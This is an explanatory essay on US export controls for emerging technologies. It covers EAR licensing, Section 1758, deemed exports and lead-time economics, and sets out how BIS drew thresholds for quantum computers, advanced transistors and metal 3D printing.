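# Export controls on emerging technologies and the problem of foreign co-development

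## What is an export control, and when is a technology "emerging"?

An export control is a legal limit on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries, organisations or people. Governments usually require a licence to send a listed item to a restricted destination, but most ordinary trade needs no licence. Controls cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

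In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a survey for the US Congress, Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) mention an early export control: Britain's eighteenth-century ban on exporting textile machinery. Several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round it. The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. After the Second World War, Congress kept controls in place because foreign demand was pushing up the price of scarce American goods. In response to the Cold War, it added foreign policy and national security as reasons for controls in the Export Control Act of 1949. That year the United States and its European allies also set up a committee, COCOM, to coordinate what they withheld from the Soviet bloc, because one country's ban does little if another sells the same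 thing.

Three departments now handle most US export controls. The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date. The previous statute expired in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force for the next seventeen years.

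### How the licence rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out five questions for an exporter: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The exporter classifies the item by finding it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for example, covers gravity meters, which are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of destinations and reasons for control. An X where the destination meets one of the item's reasons for control means the shipment needs a licence, unless it fits one of the standing exceptions. Items that appear in no entry fall into a residual class, EAR99, and can go to most of the world without a licence.

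BIS also restricts particular buyers and uses, and these restrictions can apply even to EAR99 goods. It keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence, and it restricts exports for uses such as nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. It can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Under BIS's end-user rules, goods already in transit when the notice arrives may go no further without a licence. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June 2026 to restrict two models from the AI company Anthropic.

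According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations (EAR) apply to nearly everything inside the United States and to American-origin items anywhere in the world. They also apply to some foreign-made goods if enough of the value comes from controlled American parts or software. The threshold is 25 per cent for most destinations, 10 per cent for a few that the United States treats most strictly, and zero for some sensitive items. The regulations also cover certain products made abroad directly with American technology. BIS warns that an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence.

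### Things, code and knowledge

In the statutory text in LegalFix's *Definitions*, Congress uses "item" to cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. It means the information needed to develop, produce or use a machine, not the machine itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Commerce Control List* (2022) to add palytoxin, a poison that occurs in certain corals, and three other marine toxins to entry 1C351. A vial of palytoxin would then be a controlled commodity. Entry 1E001 covers the information needed to develop or produce what 1C351 lists, so a chemist's method for making the toxin would come under control at the same time, without any change to the wording of 1E001. In AI, chips are commodities, the training program is software, and an engineer's account of why a training run failed and how to rescue it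 is technology. An item can belong to one of these categories without being on the list.

*Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) definition of technology. Technology can take the form of blueprints, formulae, manuals and computer files, but also of speech and whatever a visitor can learn by looking. The BIS glossary defines "development" as every stage before serial production, from design research to prototypes and pilot schemes, which covers nearly all work on a very new technology.

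Because knowledge counts as an item, it can be exported without a physical shipment. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists emails, conversations, video sessions and cloud downloads as means of export, along with parcels and hand luggage. A training course can also be an export. The Export Administration Act of 1979 named training as one of the forms technology could take. The 2018 definition has no such list, but it covers intangible information, and BIS counts any spoken exchange that conveys technology to a foreigner as a release. There are exemptions for university courses in the published catalogue, information already public and the results of fundamental research.

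BIS focuses on whether the recipient can read the material. Storing an unclassified technical file on a foreign server is not an export if the company encrypts the file end to end to an approved standard and does not deliberately keep it in an arms-embargoed country. But knowingly giving a foreigner the password requires the same permission as giving them the file.

The rules also apply when an American company shows controlled source code or technology to a foreign person without either of them leaving the country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

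The term "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees. A Chinese citizen with a green card may therefore read whatever her American colleagues read, while a French citizen on a work visa may need a licence for some of it.

### Section 1758

An export control list covers only what someone has thought to add, so it can miss new technologies. Congress tried to close this gap with Section 1758 of ECRA. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump from the month after enactment, traces the section to a dispute over joint ventures. A companion bill, as introduced, would have let the committee that screens foreign investment review American companies' ventures abroad, for fear that critical technology would leave through them. Over many hearings, a consensus formed that this was both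 too broad and too narrow, because harmless ventures would have needed review while the same technology could still have been exported through an ordinary sale. Congress chose to control the technology itself, regardless of the type of transaction.

The section, whose text FindLaw reproduces, requires the President to lead a standing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies", with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State taking part. The technologies must be essential to national security and not covered by existing controls, and the public must have a chance to comment. Commerce must then control whatever the process identifies. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to any country under an American embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. It need not require licences for finished products on general sale or for contributions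 to industry standards. The State Department must propose each technology to the relevant international regimes, the groups of states that agree on common control lists. If a regime has not added the technology after three years, the government may decide whether to keep controlling it alone.

When officials choose which technologies to control, they must consider how the technology is developing in foreign countries, how a control may affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. Congress did not say how much weight each factor should get, and the factors can conflict. Progress abroad makes a control less useful, but officials may still impose one. The law firm Akin Gump advises companies that want to show such progress to name the foreign supplier and attach brochures rather than make general statements. The firm also argues that controls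 imposed by one country alone tend to discourage research and investment in that country.

Akin Gump argues that a control will probably be ineffective if the technology is being developed outside the United States, or inside it with substantial help from foreign scientists and engineers. The firm offered no cases in support, and it was writing for companies that would be subject to the controls. Still, a rule against passing knowledge to people comes late if they already have it. But an engineer who knows one part of a design may not know the rest, and might not pass on what she does know.

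Congress foresaw that some technologies would be developed jointly with foreigners. When someone applies for a licence on behalf of a joint venture or joint development agreement, Commerce may require the applicant to name the foreign participants and any foreigner with a significant stake in them. Officials then decide case by case whether to allow the collaboration.

Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational". BIS asked the public for help in 2018 and again in 2020, found that sorting technologies into the two categories sometimes delayed controls, and stopped making the distinction in its 2022 toxins proposal. It said it would refer only to "Section 1758 technologies". BIS had a good reason, because a process may be a routine improvement for the one company that already has it in production and an unfinished project for every other manufacturer. The toxins were similarly hard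 to classify, since they occur in nature but the methods for synthesising and purifying them are new.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) defines "critical and emerging technologies" by how much they matter, or may come to matter, to national security. A mature technology could meet that definition, so the federal list of these technologies also does not settle how new a technology has to be.

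### From one laboratory to everywhere

Maturity is the more useful measure here. An emerging technology is one that its makers are still developing, that few organisations have mastered and that is not yet widely used. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to make it, beyond those who first developed it. As a technology diffuses, it moves from being one laboratory's discovery towards being a worldwide commodity.

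The methods for training the most capable AI models sit near the early end of the line. Researchers have published the general recipe, but only a few companies know in detail how to choose the data or keep a run stable across many thousands of chips. People all over the world use the finished models, so use has spread much further than the ability to make them. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) calls AI as a whole an emerging technology but notes that many of its basic algorithms are open source. "AI" in that broad sense covers much of the line.

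Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of things such as ions or superconducting circuits. Universities and companies in several countries have built working machines, but few people have a use for one yet, and the builders have not settled on a design.

Ordinary encryption, the scrambling that protects a bank payment or a phone message, is well established. Its algorithms are public standards, and programmers everywhere use them. The American rules for it are still oddly specific. A printed book of encryption source code lies outside the EAR, while the same code in electronic form is covered unless it is publicly available and meets further conditions. Some encryption counted as a munition until the government moved it to the Commerce list under an executive order of November 1996. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*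 states that the items that moved are exempt from mandatory review of whether foreigners can already get the same thing elsewhere.

Foreign availability, the subject of that review, means that a comparable item exists outside the controlling country's reach. The official test has four parts: the item must actually be available to a country, come from a source outside American jurisdiction, be of comparable quality, and be available in quantities large enough to defeat the control. If an item meets the test, the President may still keep the control on national security grounds, but must pursue negotiations with the supplying governments to end the supply. The procedure's list of "controlled countries" is outdated. In June 2026 it still included Estonia and Romania, which joined NATO in 2004.

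The foreign availability test works well for goods already on sale but poorly for a young technology, because it considers only whether a rival can get the technology now, and a rival usually can't get something new. Lead time, meaning how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present capability, matters more. A technology with a rival three months behind and one with a rival ten years behind may both show no foreign availability today, though a control would protect a much longer lead in the second case.

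Rivals stay behind partly because they lack know-how, the practical detail of how to design or make something. People learn much of it by doing and never write it down, so a rival that can download a published paper usually still has to hire, or work beside, someone who has the know-how. The 1979 Act defined technology as "information and know-how", but the 2018 definition mentions only information.

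The people developing an emerging technology are often already working across a border. Co-development is the joint creation of a technology by people or organisations from more than one country. It includes projects between governments, ventures between firms, and the work of foreign staff in an otherwise domestic laboratory.

A young technology has few holders, which should make it easier to guard, but they often include foreigners. The concept of a "release" fits these cases poorly because it assumes that knowledge passes to a foreigner from someone entitled to hold it. A French researcher on a work visa who devises a better training method in a Californian laboratory did not receive it from anyone. If the method is on the control list, the export happens later, when her American colleagues improve it and show her the result, or when she goes home and explains it to someone there. A government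 that wants to prevent this must withhold the method from one of the people who developed it, even though the laboratory may need her for the next improvement.

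## Why might early controls matter more than late ones?

The argument for controlling a technology early is mostly about lead time. Its best-known version is in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known in the field as the Bucy report after the panel's chair, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the semiconductor company Texas Instruments. The Pentagon had asked the panel to study how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Four subcommittees covered airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors. Most of their members were executives from those industries, including Gordon Moore of Intel.

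### How a lead wears away

The panel wanted export controls to preserve lead time, which it proposed to measure by comparing the American position with what the other country was already manufacturing and how fast that country was improving. A rival five years behind needs different treatment if it is gaining six months every year than if it is standing still.

The panel described three typical speeds of improvement. A country moves fastest on the "teaching path", where it has adequate industry, a reasonable technical base and someone abroad actively teaching it. On the "nominal gain path", a country has the same industry and technical base and supports research about as well as the United States does, but imports no technology. A country on the "slow advance path" has limited industry, little research and no foreign teacher. Export controls can stop the teaching, but they don't remove the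 engineers and factories a country already has, so a rival with strong research of its own will keep improving at a fair speed.

The panel describes two forms of technical progress. Evolutionary advances are the small improvements that engineers make in their daily work, at a nearly steady rate, as they gain experience. Revolutionary advances are jumps that depend on a new concept. They are unpredictable, but they tend to come in the early years of a technology and become rarer later. A jump can take a country to a level it might not have reached through several years of small improvements.

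The panel expected that when two countries are improving the same technology step by step, the gap between them will narrow with or without export controls. The leader has to work out each improvement itself. The follower makes improvements too, but it also picks up whatever has become general knowledge, including which approaches are worth trying. The panel called lead time "extremely perishable" for this reason. It expected the gap to close faster if many countries were practising the technology and if the follower was competent. Practice also gives the follower suppliers and trained people, who can help it absorb any breakthrough it obtains.

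A breakthrough is easier to protect when it is new, because only a few people know how to do it, and they realise it is valuable and treat it as private property. Some breakthroughs also bring a technique from another field into manufacturing. A rival then has to gain experience in that field before it can profit from the discovery, even if it already has a description of it.

The panel therefore concluded that the United States should deny an export that would be a revolutionary advance for the recipient, but could approve one that would be only an evolutionary advance. If both countries were developing the technology along the same path, officials should weigh what the recipient would gain immediately against what it would soon achieve anyway. The technology would be worth little to the recipient if officials waited long enough, but approving it too soon would provide several years of small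 improvements at once, which could help the recipient as much as a breakthrough.

The rule therefore depends on how big a step the technology is for the recipient, and only indirectly on the technology's age. A new invention is usually a large step for everyone except its inventor, so the rule tends to favour early control. But an old process can also be a large step for a country that has never used it. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, includes a similar warning that technology already obsolete in the West could still strengthen the Soviet or Chinese military.

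Another reason the panel gave for acting early is that a government can lift a control it imposed too soon, but it cannot take back know-how once a foreigner has learned it. The learner can then build on that know-how for years. This is a strong argument, though early control can also do permanent damage, for instance if foreign engineers leave and take their skills to a competing laboratory.

### How good is the evidence?

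The panel relied on its members' experience, and its report has no figures on how long American leads lasted or how much longer they lasted under controls. Its recommendation to guard know-how closely while freeing most finished products also suited companies that wanted to sell those products, although that does not make it wrong.

The panel found that companies do not always guard valuable knowledge. In three of the four industries, some had sold know-how that their competitors considered proprietary, in return for cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market. Jet engines had been the exception, because there were very few suppliers and each new engine took a lot of time and money. Then a "recent incident" persuaded the panel that engine makers would respond to Communist buyers in the same way. A control can therefore still be necessary when only a few companies hold the knowledge,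 though it is easier to enforce.

The American lead over the Soviet Union was less perishable than it might seem. OTA advised in 1979 that policy on computers and oil equipment should assume a lead of a few years at best. Yet in 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee still put the general Western advantage at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' report *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The committee cited studies by the Defense Department, which favoured strict controls, estimating that access to the forbidden technology would cut Soviet military costs by $500 million to $1 billion a year.

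It is hard to say how much of that lead was due to controls. OTA found that most of the Soviet industries that had imported significant amounts of Western technology had not narrowed the gap much in fifteen years. Imports may have replaced Soviet development work, and factory managers often had no incentive to introduce anything new. Poor incentives may therefore have protected the Western lead even where the technology got through, and a rival with better incentives might have caught up much faster with the same access.

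OTA also described a moderate view of controls, in which a country can eventually get any item it wants badly enough, by finding another supplier or developing the item itself. On this view, a control works if it delays the purchase or makes it difficult and expensive. A delay may be worth having if the leading country uses the time to move further ahead.

### What happens if the leader slows down too?

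A control can also slow the leader. Paul Krugman's *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979) presents a small model in which it matters both how fast the leader innovates and how fast others adopt its technology. The model concerns wages in rich and poor countries, but the same arithmetic applies to technological leads.

In the model, one region, the leader, invents new goods, and the other, the follower, later learns to make them. The number of goods in the world grows at a constant rate i, the rate of innovation. Goods that only the leader can make become available to the follower at a constant rate t, the rate of transfer. The leader keeps a good to itself for 1/t years on average, or five years if the transfer rate is 0.20 a year.

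In the long run, the ratio of the leader's exclusive goods to shared goods settles at i/t. To see why, call the exclusive goods E and the shared goods S:

- The total, E + S, grows at the rate i.
- Shared goods increase by tE a year, so their growth rate is tE/S.
- The ratio E/S is steady only if shared goods grow as fast as the total, which means that tE/S = i.
- Rearranging gives E/S = i/t.

If the ratio is above this level, shared goods grow faster than the total and the ratio falls, and if it is below, the ratio rises. In *The Krugman model with product innovation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Verona, a higher ratio goes with higher wages for the leader relative to the follower. The leader has to keep inventing to maintain its position, a point that *A Dynamic North South Model of Demand Induced Product Cycles* also draws from Krugman's work.

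The following invented figures show a control that halves the rate of transfer, first with a small loss of innovation and then with a large one.

| | Innovation (i) | Transfer (t) | Ratio of exclusive to shared goods | Leader's exclusive share of all goods | Average time a good stays exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 33% | 5 years |
| Control, small loss of innovation | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 44% | 10 years |
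| Control, large loss of innovation | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 29% | 10 years |

With either control, the follower waits ten years for a good instead of five. But if innovation falls to 0.04, the leader ends up with a smaller exclusive share than before, because it is inventing so little. The share stays the same if innovation falls to 0.05, half its original rate. More generally, the lead grows only if the control reduces transfer by a larger proportion than it reduces innovation.

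Even the more successful control has a drawback. If it begins when the ratio is 0.5, the leader has more exclusive goods for about thirteen years than it would have had without the control. After that it has fewer, because the world's stock of goods is growing at 8 per cent a year instead of 10. The leader is further ahead of the follower, but both have less technology than they would have had. A government worried about a military rival might be more willing to accept this than one that mainly cares about medicine or living standards.

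Cold War advisers knew that innovation mattered too. The Defense Science Board's panel considered vigorous research at home and well-chosen controls equally important to lead time. The National Academies' 1987 report, *Balancing the National Interest*, listed maintaining the domestic technological base as a principle of policy, alongside impeding Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology.

Krugman took the rates of innovation and transfer as given. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, let companies choose how much to spend on inventing and copying. In their model, copying encourages invention. When production of a copied good moves to the follower, fewer of the leader's companies remain to share the sales of its exclusive goods, so each of them sells more. The move also frees workers to develop new products. These gains outweigh the greater risk that someone will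 copy the next invention and end its profits sooner.

Conversely, this result implies that a control that makes copying more expensive would slow both copying and invention, at least while the follower's wages are far below the leader's. Copying would slow proportionally more, so the leader's exclusive share would still rise. In Grossman and Helpman's equations, even stopping all copying would lower the leader's innovation rate by less than the rate at which consumers discount the future. If that discount rate is 3 per cent a year, a fall in innovation from 0.10 to 0.04 would need an additional cause, such as the departure of foreign researchers.

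Lai (2008), in *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox*, assumed that a follower country has to spend more to copy technology faster. Under that assumption, more technology transfer raises the leader's rate of innovation and even its relative wages while the follower has few workers in the new industries, but eventually makes the leader worse off once the follower has many. If that is right, a government has more reason to worry about a large, skilled rival than about a small one, whatever the age of the technology. But the result is theoretical and concerns income rather than military power.

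None of these models gives a reason to control a technology early rather than late. In Krugman's, foreigners are as likely to learn this year how to make a good that appeared last month as one that appeared ten years ago. The case for early control needs the further claim, made in the Bucy report, that a control slows transfer more when few people know how to make the product.

Suppose that claim is correct. A late control, imposed when many companies already have the technology, might reduce transfer only from 0.20 to 0.18 and have no effect on innovation. The ratio of innovation to transfer would rise from 0.5 to about 0.56. An early control that halved transfer would raise the ratio further as long as the leader's innovation fell by less than about 44 per cent, from 0.10 to 0.056.

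Export controls may sacrifice the most innovation when a technology is young. In Krugman's model and its later versions, the follower only copies. But if foreigners also help to invent, withholding knowledge from them may directly reduce innovation, and a policy that slows a rival can also slow the leader's own laboratories. The choice between early and late control depends largely on how much innovation would be lost.

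### New technologies and hard ones

The Defense Science Board's panel ranked design and manufacturing know-how far above applied research as a source of military strength. This makes the case for very early controls weaker than the panel's discussion of breakthroughs might suggest. A technology in its earliest stage consists mostly of research, and a rival that acquires it then still has to learn how to make anything from it. The critical knowledge also comes at different stages in different industries. The panel placed it in manufacturing for semiconductors and in design and development for jet engines, whose basic science it considered largely public.

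The two findings are compatible if the breakthrough lies in how to make something. The best time to impose a control may then be after a laboratory has shown that an idea works, while a few companies are learning to produce it. A control imposed at discovery would burden researchers before there was much know-how to protect. Once production is routine in many countries, a control may protect very little.

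A rival may also struggle to use a young technology. OTA found that the Soviet Union made its most productive domestic use of imported technology in industries with well-established methods. Some of the protection an early control seems to provide may therefore exist even without the control, though a more capable rival would have less trouble using the technology.

It can also be unclear whether a young technology has any military use. OTA sorted technologies by military risk. Nuclear weapon design in the mid-1940s was at the top, because it had a direct military use and would have given other countries a capability they could not otherwise have had at the time. Fertiliser production was near the bottom, because it could help an army only by freeing money and labour for other things. The United States and its allies agreed on strict protection for the most dangerous technologies, and most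 people thought it impractical to block the least dangerous ones. The difficult cases were civilian technologies that an army might adapt.

Many emerging technologies begin as cases of that kind. OTA doubted that anyone could define the military significance of an improvement in the abstract, since even finished weapons matter only if a country faces a situation where it can use them. An early control therefore has immediate drawbacks, while its benefit may never come. But waiting for proof is risky too, because other countries may have the technology by the time its military use is obvious.

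Controlling an old technology sometimes matters more than controlling a new one. In 1972 the Soviet Union bought American precision grinding machines. Critics alleged that without them it could not then have made the fine ball bearings it needed for the guidance systems of missiles with several warheads. Metal grinding was an old technology, but if the critics were right, refusing that sale would have done more for American security than withholding many newer inventions.

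Advanced chips are an example of a technology that is widely understood but hard to make. The integrated circuit is more than sixty years old, and textbooks explain how it works, but only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Part of the reason is know-how, which, according to the panel, people can teach but seldom give away by accident. Taking a finished product apart rarely reveals how its maker currently produces it. A country can therefore buy and use chips for years without learning to make them.

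Chip manufacturing also depends on what the panel called "keystone" equipment, meaning a unique machine that completes a production line of mostly general-purpose machines. The lithography machines that print the finest patterns on modern chips are one example, and very few companies can build them. Officials can watch a few suppliers of large machines more easily than they can watch thousands of engineers, but they still need the cooperation of the countries where those suppliers are.

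Chips also keep improving. The panel concluded that controls are most effective at slowing the spread of technologies that change rapidly. A rival that learns an old chip process is still behind, because the leader has moved on. If each improvement requires experience with the one before it, a rival can stay on the same track as the leader for a long time without catching up. The panel's claim that the gap on a shared track will gradually narrow was probably too strong for industries like chipmaking. The claim fits ordinary encryption better, since any competent programmer can reproduce a published algorithm.

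### When early control is worth it

The best candidate for an early control is a technology that a rival could not soon develop alone and that only a few organisations can make, all of which the government or its close allies can regulate. The rival should also need continuing help from the people who know how to make it. If a published paper is enough, the control will fail as soon as someone publishes one. The country imposing the control should be able to keep innovating almost as fast as before without the foreigners it excludes.

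Early control is a poor choice if the rival has a similar project well under way, because little lead time is left to protect. It is also a poor choice if the foreigners it would restrict are doing much of the inventing. In that case, a narrower control on a production method or a critical machine may protect more of the lead with fewer drawbacks, even if it comes years later. If a technology is hard to make, a government may lose little by waiting until it knows which parts matter.

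The lead also has to last longer than it takes the government to write and enforce the rule. Leads in jet engines usually do, because the engines take years to develop. Frontier AI is a harder case. Few organisations can train the most capable models, and much of the skill comes from practice, which favours early control. But some of the people with that skill are foreigners, and if the closest rival is only a few months behind, a control could take effect after most of the lead has gone.

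## How can a government choose what to control before a technology is mature?

An export control on a new technology works best while few people have mastered it, but officials then know least about its military uses. The technology has often spread before its military value is clear. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but cannot yet foresee the harm it may do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many companies and customers depend on the technology that changing it is expensive.

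Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct as they learned more. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His advice is hard to apply to export controls because both waiting and acting early can have effects that are hard to reverse. A government cannot take back know-how that has already spread, which is a reason to impose a control early. But an early control may lead customers to switch to a foreign supplier, and they may not come back if it is lifted.

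### What each mistake costs

Citing the trade specialist William Reinsch, Cremean writes that excessive controls can reduce American companies' foreign revenue, disrupt supply chains and damage relations with allies. Inadequate controls can let weapons technology spread and help foreign competitors.

Civil drones are an example of controlling too much. Drones were mostly military when governments first restricted them, but farmers and film crews now use them all over the world, and the Chinese company DJI has dominated the civilian market for years. American exporters still needed licences for some drones that could not stay in the air for an hour. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, BIS eased those controls in January 2026 and made other civil drones, including some crop sprayers, eligible for an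 existing licence exception. The old rule withheld little that a foreign buyer could not get from DJI, and it slowed American companies' sales, though DJI's low prices probably hurt those companies more.

The first American controls on AI chips were too weak. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers versions with similar computing power but slower connections, which needed no licence. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed connection speed from the test. By then Chinese companies had bought many of the modified chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

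### What Section 1758 has produced

BIS began its search for emerging technologies broadly. In November 2018 it asked the public to help identify technologies that mattered to national security within fourteen categories, including AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, robotics and 3D printing. The AI category included fields as wide as computer vision and speech processing. A control on either entire field would have covered software in ordinary phones.

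The controls that followed were far narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Emerging Technology Division* lists 47 controls under Section 1758 between May 2019 and December 2024. More than half cover individual substances: 24 precursor chemicals, all added on one day in June 2020, and the four marine toxins that BIS proposed controlling in 2022. The others include deep-water listening equipment, encryption algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and machines that make peptides automatically. Only one control is specifically for AI software, and it has expired.

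The other 46 are multilateral controls, made through one of two international groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has about forty members, coordinates controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological weapons. At least some of these controls began with the groups. *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes four that Wassenaar members had agreed to in December 2021. BIS decided that these four met the Section 1758 criteria and published them before the rest of the Wassenaar package, though not until August 2022. In that case, Section 1758 sped up controls that other governments had already accepted.

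BIS dropped the distinction between "emerging" and "foundational" technologies in 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it was facing criticism of its pace and expected the change to make reviews by other departments more efficient. The change did not affect the screening of foreign investment, which had never depended on the distinction. The pace has not clearly increased. Since the change, the official list has gained the four Wassenaar items, the four toxins and the peptide machines.

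The slow pace may be partly deliberate. Cremean argues that agencies have declined to impose substantial controls on AI software because many of them would be ineffective. This is plausible because so many of the basic methods are public. But the record would look similar if agencies were struggling to get several departments and dozens of foreign governments to agree.

### The temporary classification

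BIS can use a temporary classification called 0Y521 to control an item before other governments agree to do the same. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the type of item, so software is classified as 0D521. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can normally renew it twice while the United States asks other countries to adopt the same control.

In January 2020 BIS used it for software that trains a neural network to analyse satellite images and "point clouds", three-dimensional maps made of measured points. Such software could help an intelligence analyst find military vehicles or a city count houses. BIS limited the control to programs with four features, including a graphical interface for marking examples of the object to be found.

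The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) renewed the control in 2021 and 2022. According to BIS, the United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement but did not get consensus. The control expired in January 2023, so this software now falls into the residual class EAR99 unless another entry covers it.

The control was easy to correct, as Collingridge advised, because it ended automatically when other countries did not support it. It probably had little effect while it lasted, because a developer could avoid it by leaving out one of the four features, and free tools for similar work were already available.

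### How the 2024 rule drew its lines

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a much larger set of controls without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added eighteen entries to the control list, covering areas including quantum computers, chipmaking and metal 3D printing. The rule took effect the day it appeared, and the public could comment afterwards. Several allies had already adopted similar controls.

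The test for quantum computers has two parts. One is the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, that work and that the machine can fully control and connect to one another. The other is how often the machine makes a mistake in a C-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another. BIS combined them as follows:

| Working, connected qubits | Controlled if the error rate is at or below |
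|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 to 349 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 350 to 499 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 500 to 699 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The permitted error rate rises with size because a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct or reduce them. BIS reasoned that neither qubit count nor error rate was enough alone. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits, so a control based only on qubit count would miss some of the most advanced designs.

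BIS chose 34 qubits, slightly ahead of the technology, because it expected a "near-term generation" of machines to reach that number at the specified error rates. This required officials to judge what level of engineering would lead to much larger machines, which is easier than predicting exactly what anyone would use a quantum computer for. They could still be wrong about which designs will succeed. The entry excludes quantum annealers, which work on a different principle.

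Any threshold of this kind produces odd results for products close to it. For example, a computer with an error rate of 5 in 10,000 is controlled under this entry if it has 100 qubits but not if it has 99.

BIS also controlled some of the equipment and materials needed to build quantum computers. These include refrigerators that cool the machines almost to absolute zero, and BIS based their limit on the cooling power of systems then on sale. The weakest systems tend to be used for basic research and the strongest for developing larger computers, but BIS acknowledged that the distinction "is not clear-cut". The limit for purified silicon and germanium is easier to enforce because sellers already supply certificates showing which isotopes the material contains, and an inspector can check these against the rule.

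Metal 3D printing was harder to divide, because the industry had more than thirty years of research behind it and already made parts for aircraft and missiles. BIS used a combination of features instead of a single number. A controlled printer must:

- melt or fuse the metal with a laser, an electron beam or an electric arc;
- work in a vacuum or an inert gas;
- watch the metal with certain sensors as it builds the part;
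- adjust the process automatically in response to what the sensors detect.

A printer that only records the sensor readings is not covered. BIS wanted to restrict a coming generation of precise machines while leaving most existing printers uncontrolled. It expected the new machines to make military parts that standard printers could not.

BIS defined its control on advanced transistors by their structure. It controlled the know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel the current flows through. This know-how included "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step. BIS left out chip layout and the vertical version of the structure found in some memory chips. The focus on manufacturing fits the Defense Science Board's 1976 view that the critical knowledge in semiconductors lay there.

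### Why allies had to match the controls

The rule requires a licence to send the listed items to any other country, even a close ally. An exception called Implemented Export Controls removes this requirement only if the destination's government has adopted equivalent technical limits for that item. A country that controls quantum computers but not 3D printers can therefore qualify only for quantum computers. Where the exception doesn't apply, BIS normally approves licences for exports to most Wassenaar members and refuses them for China and Russia. It decides other cases individually.

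The condition makes it harder for a restricted buyer to get the same machine from an ally, and it gives each ally a reason to adopt the controls. It also reduces the risk that American companies will lose sales to allied competitors with looser rules. It avoids the problem that ended the satellite software control, because willing governments can act without consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia.

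Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) reports that the group of eligible countries was small at first. Within two weeks BIS had added Denmark, Finland and Japan for certain items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024). The speed suggests that those governments had already prepared their own rules. Such cooperation takes time to arrange, so the controls took longer to prepare than the short interval between publication and enforcement implies.

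Allies cannot supply all the foreign help a young field needs. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) describes a general licence that lets laboratories keep sharing most controlled quantum technology with foreign staff, including Chinese citizens, if they report it to BIS.

### Where the process stood in late 2026

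The government's latest list of critical and emerging technologies, published in August 2026, is about as broad as the 2018 notice. It has fourteen headings, including biotechnology, quantum information, semiconductors, hypersonics and nuclear energy. AI comes under "super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". Before a listed technology needs an export licence, BIS has to write a rule specifying which products and know-how are covered.

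One such rule may be coming. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), the White House budget office received an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls" from BIS on 4 June 2026. The official description mentioned only changes "based on Section 1758 technology controls", without naming a technology.

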